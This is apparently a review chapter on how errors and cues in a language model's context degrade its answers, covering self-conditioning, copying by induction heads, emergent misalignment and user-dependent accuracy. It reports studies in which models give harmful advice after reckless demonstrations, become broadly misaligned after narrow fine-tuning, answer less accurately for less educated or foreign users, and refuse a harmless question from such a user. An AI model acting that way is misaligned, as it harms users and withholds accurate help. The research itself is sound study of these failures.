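Demonstrations come from someone else, but in a long task a model also reads its own earlier answers, which may contain mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such mistakes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt gives a whole number between −99 and 99 for each of 100 common words. At each turn the user names one or more words, and the model adds their numbers to a running total and reports the new total.

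Accuracy on this task declines over many turns, but that could be because the conversation gets long. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so a planted error didn't lower the score by itself.

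With no planted errors, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell consistently as the share of planted errors rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, a model's growing tendency to err when its context contains its own earlier errors. They plotted accuracy at each error rate but didn't list the values, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

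The paper concludes in its main text that increasing model size does not remove self-conditioning, and claims in a caption that it makes self-conditioning worse. The caption's claim depends on how self-conditioning is measured, because a model that scores nearly 100% with a clean history has more points to lose than one that already scored poorly.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models when reasoning was switched on. They were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether all or none of the earlier answers were wrong. Asking Gemma 3 models to write out their steps did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the Qwen3 models to give the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. As a second possible reason, they note that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns and that the models' new reasoning did not refer back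 to their earlier answers.

Reinforcement learning alone may not be enough to make a model answer correctly after earlier wrong answers. Nam and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on questions about what other people think, and it scored 10% when the assistant had already answered the same question wrongly in three turns. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such questions raised the score to 29%, and training with wrong answers planted in the conversations raised it to 69.5%. However, training with planted wrong answers did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts.

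Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning outside their artificial task. They used written notes on failed runs by AI agents to estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. The estimates are rough, because an agent may repeat a failed search only because it has no better idea.

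### One wrong number, carried forward

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026), a follow-up, shows how hard it is to interpret a persistent error. Qwen3-8B processed a list of records without reasoning first. For each record, it wrote a line that included a count of the records so far. It never got the count wrong in 20 runs of 400 steps.

Serval then changed the count in one of the model's own lines, at about step 100, to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still ten too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. In a second set of 20 runs, a reminder of the true count came before each new record. The model returned to the right count in every run, usually at the next step.

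Serval chose the name "pattern continuation" for the first outcome before the experiment, but he now considers it an overinterpretation. The model may have been continuing a pattern, but it may instead have been adding one to the previous number or treating its last answer as authoritative. It was also instructed to carry the count forward.

Another reason not to treat this as self-conditioning is that the model made no new counting mistakes after the planted error. Each number was one higher than the last, so all the later steps would be correct under the scoring rule that Sinha and colleagues used. A model imitating a careless clerk should have begun to skip records or count some twice.

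Serval's results also suggest that errors can become more frequent late in a task even when the model has made no earlier ones. The model had to flag any record it had already processed. On steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, its error rate at this rose from 0.11% in the first 200 steps to 1.3% afterwards on one computer, with a similar rise on another. Each computer had only five late errors, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to keep the clean-history control that Sinha and colleagues used.

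### Evidence about an author, or a pattern to continue?

Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as a drift "toward a personality that makes errors", which would be a form of author inference. But their experiment is also consistent with surface pattern continuation. In a history full of wrong totals, the totals don't follow from the numbers in the dictionary, and a model could be continuing that pattern.

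Planting errors in one task and testing the model on a different one would help separate the explanations. If incorrect sums in the prompt led a model to make more mistakes in spelling or history, copying would be a poor explanation. When the question stays the same, copying is often enough to explain the errors. Nam and colleagues repeated a wrong answer to a difficult science question ten times, and between 75% and 99% of the models' incorrect answers matched the planted one. This share rose from 75% at 3 billion parameters to 90% at 7 billion in the Qwen2.5 models, but fell from 90% at 3 billion to 77% at 8 billion in the Llama models, so size had no consistent effect.

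In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) did change the question, but he varied opinions instead of errors. He planted "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, then measured how this changed the model's answer to another question about chess. The second answer moved towards the first for some pairs of questions and away from it for others, so the 22 models he tested weren't just repeating a word.

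Part of the mechanism was the same in every model. Removing a single activation direction shared across subjects as different as foods and social groups eliminated at least 83% of the effect. However, how the network used that information varied with model size. In the three smallest assistant models, ten attention heads accounted for all the effect, but in models with 70 billion parameters or more, the top ten accounted for only 28–40%. A small group of copying heads, like the five that Halawi and colleagues found in GPT-J, may therefore explain less in a larger model.

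Larger models may also be better at distinguishing planted text from their own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain assistant models were about the next token in different texts. Models with about 2 billion parameters were roughly as uncertain about their own text as about other models' text. Models with about 70 billion parameters were less uncertain about their own text, by 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If a large model treats a planted error as someone else's, a test with planted errors could underestimate the effect of the model's own errors. This problem should be greater for long answers, because a bare number or a single "Yes" has little style to recognize.

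### One effect or several?

The best numbers for comparing the three measures come from reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a wrong solution to it, and told them to check the solution before answering. The next table averages the published scores over eight sets of problems in math, science, code, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. In the baseline, models got the question without a solution. The gaps and ratios are calculated from unrounded averages.

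| Model | Question alone | With a wrong solution | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.0% | 24.2% | 31.8 points | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.9% | 50.4% | 16.5 points | 0.75 |
| Nemotron-7B | 59.3% | 42.0% | 17.4 points | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-32B | 74.4% | 54.9% | 19.5 points | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.3% | 29.4% | 22.9 points | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.4% | 39.7% | 21.6 points | 0.65 |

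In each family, the larger model did better with the wrong solution and kept a larger share of its accuracy. The gap halved in one family and hardly changed in the others. Individual tasks could differ from the average, as on a test of reasoning about code, where Nemotron's gap grew from 8 points in the smaller model to 23 in the larger and its ratio fell from 0.81 to 0.70, much as in the invented example.

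The table also shows that reasoning, which protected Qwen3 from wrong totals in earlier turns, did not protect it from a wrong solution to the current question. One likely cause is that Cheng and colleagues told the models to examine the wrong solution, whereas the models in the running-total task could work without looking back. Even when told outright that the solution was wrong, the models still did much worse on most tasks. On arithmetic puzzles, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions written without it, which suggests that the models had copied part of the method.

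Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that larger models compound their errors more. He checked factual claims in long answers by Qwen3 models. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 29% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter one. After an unsupported claim, this risk was 1.08 times as high in the small model and 1.71 times as high in the large one, which implies rates of about 80% and 50%.

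The models differ less in relative terms when supported claims are counted instead. The small model's rate of supported claims falls from 26% after a supported claim to 20% after an unsupported one, and the large model's falls from 71% to 50%. The gap grows from 6 to 21 points, but the ratio only falls from 0.77 to 0.71. The relative risk of an unsupported claim is higher for the large model partly because the small model's rate is already 74% after a supported claim, so it can't increase by more than about a third. Chakrabarti also observed these errors instead of planting them, so some runs of unsupported claims may come from obscure subjects. He reduced this problem by checking answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

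The same ceiling affects his comparison of the beginnings and ends of answers. On one set of biographies, the smallest model's rate of unsupported claims started at 97% and rose by 1.6% of that value, while the 32-billion-parameter model's rate more than tripled, from 14% to about 45%. The larger model's final rate was still less than half the smallest model's starting rate.

Increasing a model's size usually raises correctness after a poor prompt, and it can make the model better both at detecting a bad pattern and at resisting one. Which ability matters more depends on the task and the model's training, so the gap and the ratio can each rise or fall with size. Even if the ratio fell with size in every experiment, that would show only that larger models were more sensitive to errors in the prompt, since either better author inference or better copying could cause the fall.

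## Is the model inferring an author or continuing a surface pattern?

Author inference and surface pattern continuation both predict that errors in a prompt lead to errors in the output, so only experiments in which their predictions differ can distinguish them. The comparison should also include damaged input as a third explanation, because prompts full of errors are often unfamiliar to the model.

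| Test | Author inference | Surface pattern continuation | Damaged input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on one subject, then a question on another | Accuracy falls | No change | Accuracy falls if the prompt is unfamiliar |
| Weaker style, same content | Accuracy falls | Output copies the style, accuracy holds | Accuracy falls after any unfamiliar style, even a polished one |
| Same errors, credited to someone else | Effect shrinks | Effect remains | Effect remains |
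| Intervention inside the model | Changing a skill trait changes accuracy on every subject | Removing copying heads ends the effect | Neither helps |
| Missing information restored | Little change while other signs of the writer remain | Little change | Output recovers |

The middle column applies only if the pattern is specific, such as a recurring misspelling. A model could also continue a pattern as general as "every answer so far is wrong", which would lower its accuracy on other subjects too.

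Earlier experiments cover parts of the last two rows, with mixed results. Karvonen's skill vector improved a chess network's play. In another experiment, removing a few attention heads that copy false labels narrowed the gap those labels caused. Rewriting patients' stories as clinical cases improved diagnoses, but changed the voice as well as the clarity. In the Codex test, quality fell even though no information was missing.

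### Truthfulness across subjects

Joshi and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence that quality carries over between subjects. They used a probe on Alpaca's activations to predict whether its answer to a question would be truthful. The probe did no better than chance on the instruction that preceded every question, but its score rose over the course of the question and was highest at the end. The probe could have been picking up which topics Alpaca knows more about, so they also scored it within each of the six largest topics, and it beat chance in all but one. Using activations from the end of the finished answer improved the score only a little.

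Besides style or a false assumption, the probe could have been detecting how hard each question is to answer truthfully, which varies within a topic.

Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca, training it further on a small set of examples. They used 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, with either truthful or untruthful answers, and tested the model on the rest. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't help the model answer whether one day's weather reflects the climate. As controls, they fine-tuned the model on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering collections. The table shows the share of truthful answers.

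| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | Another set of misconceptions, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Truthfulness also rose on whole categories that the researchers had left out of the training data. They conclude that Alpaca already had a representation of truthful writers, and that fine-tuning led the model to use it for every question. In support, they note that training on 20% of the data worked as well as training on 80%, and that 20 truthful examples in the prompt, with no training, also raised truthfulness substantially.

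A simpler rule, denying whatever the question assumes, could explain much of this. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. A model that learned this rule would improve on every category, and it would need few examples to learn it. The other set of misconceptions partly tests this explanation. There the gain from truthful answers was about 5 points, but each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so there may be no real gain. The fall after untruthful answers was too large to be due to chance.

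Training Alpaca on TriviaQA's correct answers seems to have made it less truthful about misconceptions. If the model treated correct answers as evidence of a well-informed writer, we would expect it to become more truthful. Joshi and colleagues argue that TriviaQA's questions have no popular wrong answers, so a correct answer reveals little about whether the writer believes myths. That is reasonable, but it would explain unchanged truthfulness better than a decline.

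### When sources share features

The synthetic arithmetic data avoid these problems because the researchers controlled all of the network's training data. In the carry-over experiment, agents A, B and C wrote equations with four operators, while agents D to G used only three of them in training. The network then had to complete equations in which D to G used the fourth operator.

In one version, training agents A and B were mostly right about every operator and C was mostly wrong. The network gave the true answer on the fourth operator for agent G, who had been right about the other three, and the false answer for agent D, who had been wrong about them. In the other version, A, B and C were each right about only two operators, with little overlap. The network tended to give the false answer even for G. The training agent most like G shared two of its true beliefs but was wrong about the fourth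 operator.

Copying from the prompt can't explain this result, because the prompt contained only an agent's name and one unfinished equation. The network must have learned which agents resemble each other and used that resemblance to predict behavior it had never seen. It carried truthfulness over to a new operator only if truthful agents in its training data tended to be truthful about everything.

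However, the network is given the agent's name, so it doesn't have to do the hardest part of author inference, which is identifying the writer from the text. Joshi and colleagues list this as a limitation, and add that they made true and false answers equally easy to compute. In real text, a popular myth may be simpler to state than its correction.

Probes on the network's last layer tested whether it computes only the answer its agent would give. They predicted the true answer for 92–100% of equations and the false one for 79–96%, whichever agent was writing. For the answer to an unrelated operation, the figures were about 45–48% and 24–25%. The network therefore seems to compute both answers before outputting the one that fits the agent, much as Maia-2 represents threats that it does not act on at low ratings.

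### Bad advice in the prompt

Related research looks at harmful answers rather than inaccurate ones. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues (2025) found that a few narrow harmful examples in the prompt can cause the same effect without any training. They attribute this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and instructions to put the context first made the effect stronger.

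Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe that result and test what causes it in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight answers containing risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. In one condition, the answers appeared as demonstrations in question-and-answer form, with a space for the next answer. In the other, the same answers appeared as excerpts from documents to consult.

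The model gave harmful answers more often after demonstrations than after documents, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 points for sports. After documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap persisted on the 35 questions furthest from money, danger and medicine, where 28.6% of answers were harmful after finance demonstrations and 1.1% after finance documents. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model that had seen demonstrations recommended cutting off social support. The prompt contained no such advice, so the model had generalized from recklessness about one subject to recklessness about another.

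Demonstrations are also stronger evidence than documents about whoever answers next. Someone who answers eight questions recklessly will probably answer the ninth the same way, while excerpts by other people are only weak evidence about the next answer. Liu and colleagues found that the question-and-answer layout by itself made no difference. When they labeled the question-and-answer pairs as negative examples or as other people's cases, the model gave no harmful answers.

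Other conditions fit author inference less well. An assistant's own earlier turns should be the strongest evidence of how it will write. But when the researchers put the harmful answers into those turns without asking the model to continue in the same way, the rate of harmful answers was between 0% and 4.8%. When they did ask, Gemini's rate rose by about 45 points, and it rose equally when the answers came from a software tool instead of the assistant. A request to continue the style of the documents produced harmful answers 68.0% of the time. In these conditions, Gemini seems to have followed the apparent user request, regardless of who had written the harmful text.

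With the same request, Grok 4.1 gave harmful answers 35.2% of the time after finance advice in its own earlier turns, but less than 2% of the time after the same advice from a tool. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between demonstrations and documents. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the effect as a property of particular models, and say ordinary instruction-following could explain the role of the request.

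These experiments measured recklessness rather than skill. Demonstrations containing false beliefs come closer to testing knowledge, and they also produced more harmful answers than documents did, by 16.4 points in Gemini. But the outcome measured was still harmful advice, so the result doesn't show that false beliefs about one subject made answers about another less accurate.

### Odd generalization from narrow training

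Fine-tuning can produce even broader changes from narrower cues. Betley and colleagues trained models on outdated names for birds, and the models then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one of a few dozen known cases. Repeating a pattern of bird names wouldn't explain the change in other answers, but the result makes sense if the model treated the names as evidence about when the writer lived.

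Betley and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned models on code with security flaws and found that the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Most of this broad effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The flaws were the same in both versions, but their purpose was different. A teacher who writes flawed code to illustrate a flaw wouldn't be expected to harm people in other ways.

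*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports an intervention, on a small set of activation directions that exist before fine-tuning and are common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had no such fine-tuning raised the rate as high as 45.4%. If those directions represent a kind of writer, this experiment is close to Karvonen's, but with a different trait.

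Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far a base or assistant model's activations on each test question were from its average activation on the training questions. The further a question was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. A complete switch to an evil persona should have affected distant questions as much as near ones.

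Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted. The average correlation was −0.08 when the prompt told the model to be evil and +0.43 when it contained eight evil answers. They conclude that fine-tuning has a fundamentally different effect from prompting. However, they measured distance from the insecure code in every case. The eight evil answers were replies to general questions, and the prompt didn't contain that code, so there was little reason for the answers' effect to fade with distance from it.

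The two papers' findings also differ on whether different training data affect a shared representation. Li and colleagues found that the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar, but that those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the insecure-code direction raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Li and colleagues calculated one direction from each fine-tuned model, whereas the researchers in the persona experiment looked for several in the original model, which may partly explain the disagreement.

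A writer who gives bad medical advice is more likely than average to give bad financial advice, but the bad medical advice is weaker evidence about how well they would answer a question about poetry. A model that infers an author could therefore show an effect that weakens gradually as topics become less similar, rather than a complete switch. Ordinary learning from similar examples could produce the same pattern.

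*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a reasoning model rewarded for incorrect advice began to mention other personas, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", in its written reasoning. This is suggestive evidence that the model infers an author, although written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how a model reached its answer.

A model can also learn the traits of a character it resembles. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), an assistant trained on stories took on the behavior of the more assistant-like characters. The researchers suspected the model was matching a pattern in the several assistant turns before the behavior, so they moved the trigger to the first turn. The effect was smaller but remained, even though there were no earlier turns to copy.

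The larger collection that Ye and colleagues built is harder to explain as author inference. They used automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in one of eight ways, including giving it a 19th-century persona and making it show signs of distress. One dataset of everyday questions and answers led a model to apologize repeatedly when criticized. When 21 machine learning researchers guessed what such datasets would do, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

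If a dataset changes a model by suggesting a kind of writer, an expert reader should often notice the same suggestion, and the effects should also appear in other models trained on similar text. Ye and colleagues found that 84% of the datasets whose effects all three AI judges predicted affected all five other models they tried, compared with 53% of the datasets whose effects no judge predicted. Datasets with less predictable effects may therefore depend more on peculiarities of one model. But the search selected for surprising effects, so we can infer little from this collection about how often ordinary training works that way.

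Two cautions apply to all the fine-tuning results. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that common measures of emergent misalignment depend on the questions and the grader, and can score lost ability as bad intent. Training also changes more than the intended trait. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) included a neutral control that taught models to speak as a person. In Llama-3.1-8B, this alone caused a 33-point drop in how often the model suggested that distressed users seek help.

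### Evidence in context and evidence in training

Although a prompt and fine-tuning can produce similar behavior, they affect different parts of the mixture formula. A prompt supplies evidence about the author of one text and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Later text in the same prompt can outweigh that evidence, and it doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weight of each type of author before the model receives a prompt, and it can also change how the model writes as each type.

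Suppose fine-tuning on buggy files raised the share of careless programmers in the invented example from 30% to 90%. After three correct functions, the predicted bug rate would then be 29.3% instead of 8.4%, so a good opening would no longer lead to good work.

Fine-tuning results are therefore stronger evidence that a model has a broad trait that narrow examples can change than that it infers the trait when reading a prompt. The in-context experiments test inference more directly, but in them the model can copy from the prompt.

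### How a network copies

Researchers understand one copying mechanism well. Attention heads called induction heads complete a sequence that has occurred before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence A B C A B, in which the model has to predict what follows the second B. In the simplest version, two heads in different layers do this together:

1. An earlier head, the previous-token head, writes information about each token into the position after it. The position of C now carries the information that B came before it.
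2. At the second B, the induction head looks for an earlier position that carries the information "B came before". It finds C. This step is called prefix matching.
3. The induction head then raises the probability of C as the next token. This step is called copying.

The same steps can reproduce a spelling mistake. Suppose a model splits "definately" into "defin" and "ately". If the misspelling has already occurred once, an induction head can raise the probability of "ately" when "defin" appears again, without any estimate of how well the author spells.

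Small attention-only models became worse at learning from their prompts when researchers removed their induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that these heads appear abruptly during training, just as that ability sharply improves. Larger models use more complicated versions. In GPT-2, for example, an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes their positions to a later one, according to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

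Induction heads don't always need an exact match. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes some that match a token to an earlier one with a related meaning, then promote a token related to the one that came next. The paper also describes heads that suppress copying, for example so that a model doesn't complete "All's fair in love and" with a second "love".

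### Codex and the irrelevant function

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, showed how strongly copying can affect a code model. They put an irrelevant function before each HumanEval problem. The function had the opening and description of another, randomly chosen problem, with a single line in place of a solution. The table shows how Codex responded.

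| Line in the irrelevant function | Problems solved | Outputs that repeat the line |
|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant function | 32.9% | |
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 2.4% | 91.7% |
| `pass` | 3.0% | 92.7% |
| `assert False` | 3.3% | 92.7% |
| `return False` | 4.9% | 65.6% |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 10.6% | 62.2% |

Without the irrelevant function, Codex wrote these lines in 0% to 11.5% of its outputs, and CodeGen behaved similarly. Codex's lower scores therefore came largely from repeating a line, even where this contradicted the description of what the function should return.

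This is strong evidence that Codex was continuing a surface pattern, but author inference doesn't predict a very different result. The first two lines in the table are standard placeholders for functions that programmers haven't written yet, and a file that begins with an unfinished function may well be a template full of them. Printing "Hello world!" is a less usual substitute for a solution, and Codex repeated that line less often, though still in most outputs.

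A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Jones and Steinhardt wrote a flawed version of the function that Codex had to complete. It began with lines of the correct solution and ended with a loop that printed each input. When the prompt followed this version with at least one line of the correct solution, Codex used the opening of the loop in 32% to 61% of its solutions and the print statement in 26% to 44%. Most of these solutions weren't exact copies of the flawed function. Codex sometimes included the loop in a correct solution, which imitation of an incompetent programmer wouldn't explain.

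These prompts encourage copying because they contain something that fits the next function, whereas the bugs in the original Codex test didn't fit it. The two results are compatible if a model copies specific code where it can and otherwise continues something more general.

### What style suggests about a writer

A model can match a writer's quality by inference only if it can judge the writer from the text. Language models can often infer personal details about a writer. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, cites Staab and colleagues (2023), among others, as establishing that models infer authors' attributes from text.

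Lee's own study shows how style can mislead models. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 answered an exam question about whether they were happy. The youngest wrote formally and cautiously, calling happiness "a concept that has numerous interpretations". The oldest wished for season tickets to hockey games. Lee asked six models to match the answers with the writers' ages and genders. Random guessing would get one match in three right on average.

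| Model | Correct matches | 17-year-old's answer given to an adult | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% | 88% |

When Lee gave no list of ages to choose from, every model did worse on the youngest writer. Three models never came within three years of the right age, and even Claude Fable 5 came that close in only 26% of trials. Adding one sentence about how writers may adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but made no detectable difference for the three weakest models.

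Guessing an adult may have been a reasonable inference, since formal writing and age often go together and Lee chose these texts because they were exceptions. The study used only three texts on one topic and had no human judges for comparison, so it can't establish how often models are wrong about age. It does show that a model can make a confident but mistaken inference about a writer from style.

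Such guesses are only indirect evidence on the main question, because a model that can name a writer's age when asked may not use that information when it continues the text. Age is also different from skill. A more useful experiment would have a base model continue the 17-year-old's answer. If it went on to mention a mortgage and grown children, it would be writing as the adult it had wrongly inferred, and it could not have copied those details from the original text.

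Changes of style are weak evidence of author inference by themselves, because they can affect a model for reasons unrelated to authors. Li and colleagues added random tokens, which probably reveal nothing about an author, to the ends of questions for their fine-tuned models. This changed the harmfulness of the answers by an average of 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model.

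Format also has a large effect on emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, and insecure code as advice, and found that moving from advice to code reduced misalignment. A test of author inference therefore needs several styles that suggest the same level of skill, so that researchers can separate the effect of the writer's apparent ability from the effect of any one format.

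### An experiment to separate them

The best test would control both the training text and who the errors are attributed to. Researchers could train two small models from scratch, each on a different collection of history and arithmetic answers by invented writers, with no names or labels in the text. In the first collection, each writer is either careful in both subjects or careless in both. In the second, a writer's care in history is unrelated to their care in arithmetic. The overall error rates are the same in both collections.

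The prompt would then contain three wrong history answers and a new arithmetic question. Given the error rates of the invented programmers, an ideal predictor trained on the first collection would assign a 39.8% probability to a wrong arithmetic answer. One trained on the second would assign 15.5%, the overall average. A model that copied specific errors, or was confused by the unusual prompt, should do about equally well in both cases.

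A model trained on the first collection could still learn that errors follow errors without connecting them to a writer, so the collections would also need writers who quote other people's answers. If careful and careless writers quote wrong answers equally often, a quoted error is no evidence of which kind of writer is quoting it. After three quoted errors, a model that tracks writers should return to 15.5%, while one that only tracks errors should stay near 39.8%.

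Researchers could then compute a skill direction from the first model's activations on texts about a third subject and check whether adding it restores accuracy in arithmetic, with random directions of the same size as a control. They would also remove the attention heads that copy tokens. Joshi and colleagues have done part of this, but they told the network which agent was writing. Liu and colleagues varied the attribution, but they could not control what their models learned in training.

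### One mechanism or two?

Author inference and surface pattern continuation may be less distinct inside a network than in the table. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that some induction heads copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. These heads do tasks that depend on meaning, such as translating a word. The false-label heads in GPT-J also relied on meaning.

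A more abstract version of the same process could match on correctness. If a writer's earlier answers were wrong, the network would raise the probability of another wrong answer, whatever the subject. To do this well, it would need to track which answers belonged to which writer. If it also associated wrong answers with careless spelling and muddled reasoning, because they occur together in its training text, it would be estimating a hidden trait of the writer. That would be author inference, even if the network learned to do it by extending its machinery for copying.

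Existing evidence suggests that the levels are at least partly separate. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the heads that copy tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word, so the concept heads could work without the token-copying heads. Given a badly written prompt, a model could therefore copy the misspellings through one set of heads while a separate estimate of the writer lowered the accuracy of the rest of the output. Correcting only one of these effects would then recover only part of the lost quality.

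## Does an assistant adjust its answers to the user it infers?

In a chat, the user and the assistant are separate writers, so a poor answer to a poor prompt may come from the assistant's estimate of its reader. The mixture formula can describe this if the hidden type is the kind of user instead of the kind of author. Accommodation can change the wording of a reply, its correctness or both, as in these invented answers to the question of why ice floats:

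| Reply | Wording | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| "Hydrogen bonds hold frozen water in an open lattice, so ice is less dense than the liquid." | Technical | Correct |
| "Water takes up more room when it freezes, so ice is light for its size." | Simple | Correct |
| "Ice floats because cold things are lighter than warm things." | Simple | Wrong |

An assistant that gives a chemist a technical reply and a child a simple, correct one has adjusted usefully. The child gets less detail but learns nothing false. Giving the child an equally simple but wrong reply would lose accuracy without making the answer easier to read. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, arguing that a model may fit its phrasing and complexity to the user but should keep the facts the same.

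### Users who state their education and country

Clumsy writing can hide information as well as suggest something about the writer, as the FABLE prompts showed. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by having the user state who they are. In 2022, Perez and colleagues described users as "very educated" or "very uneducated" before asking questions from TruthfulQA. They reported that models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated, and called this sandbagging.

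In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) point out that Perez and colleagues used only one set of questions, on models that weren't publicly available. Perez and colleagues also didn't report accuracy for questions without a description, so we can't tell whether one description lowered accuracy or the other raised it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on TruthfulQA and on 1,000 multiple-choice science questions from SciQ. They put a short first-person biography before each question and compared the models' answers with their answers to the question alone. On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for the less educated users. But those users' biographies were also written differently. Jimmy from Texas, for example, says he "didn't get much schoolin'", so the worse results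 could come from his education or from his dialect.

A follow-up experiment helps separate the two. It used pairs of biographies that differed only in education, with identical hobbies and very similar wording. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
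| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 showed no significant differences here, so its earlier losses probably had more to do with how the biographies were written than with the education they stated. Llama 3 lost at least 11 points on SciQ after every biography, and did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. It seems to have been distracted by the extra text rather than adjusting its answers to the reader.

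Claude's results are the clearest evidence that a stated identity can lower accuracy. Low education lowered Claude's SciQ accuracy by 25.5 points for the Iranian user but only 2.4 points for the American. Nationality alone had a much smaller effect. In an experiment with biographies of doctoral students, Claude scored 2 to 6 points lower on TruthfulQA for Iranian students than it did with no biography, and 3 to 4 points higher for Chinese students. The biographies came from different real students and varied in wording, so the gaps may not be entirely due to nationality.

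Part of Claude's loss of accuracy came from unanswered questions, which the scoring counted as not correct. Across the experiments, Claude declined to choose an option for 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. GPT-4 almost never declined. In one case, Claude evidently had the answer to a question about which bombs release most of their energy as heat, since it named nuclear bombs when the question came without a biography. It refused to answer a less educated Russian user and suggested talking about fishing instead.

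Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, following Perez and colleagues, that human ratings may have caused the loss of accuracy. If raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm what they already believe, training will favor popular errors for users who resemble those raters. The losses should then be largest on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular beliefs. GPT-4 and Llama 3 partly fit this prediction, because in the main experiment their losses for less educated users were significant only on the TruthfulQA questions designed to be hardest to answer truthfully. Claude doesn't fit it, because its loss for the less educated Iranian user was more than twice as large on SciQ as on TruthfulQA.

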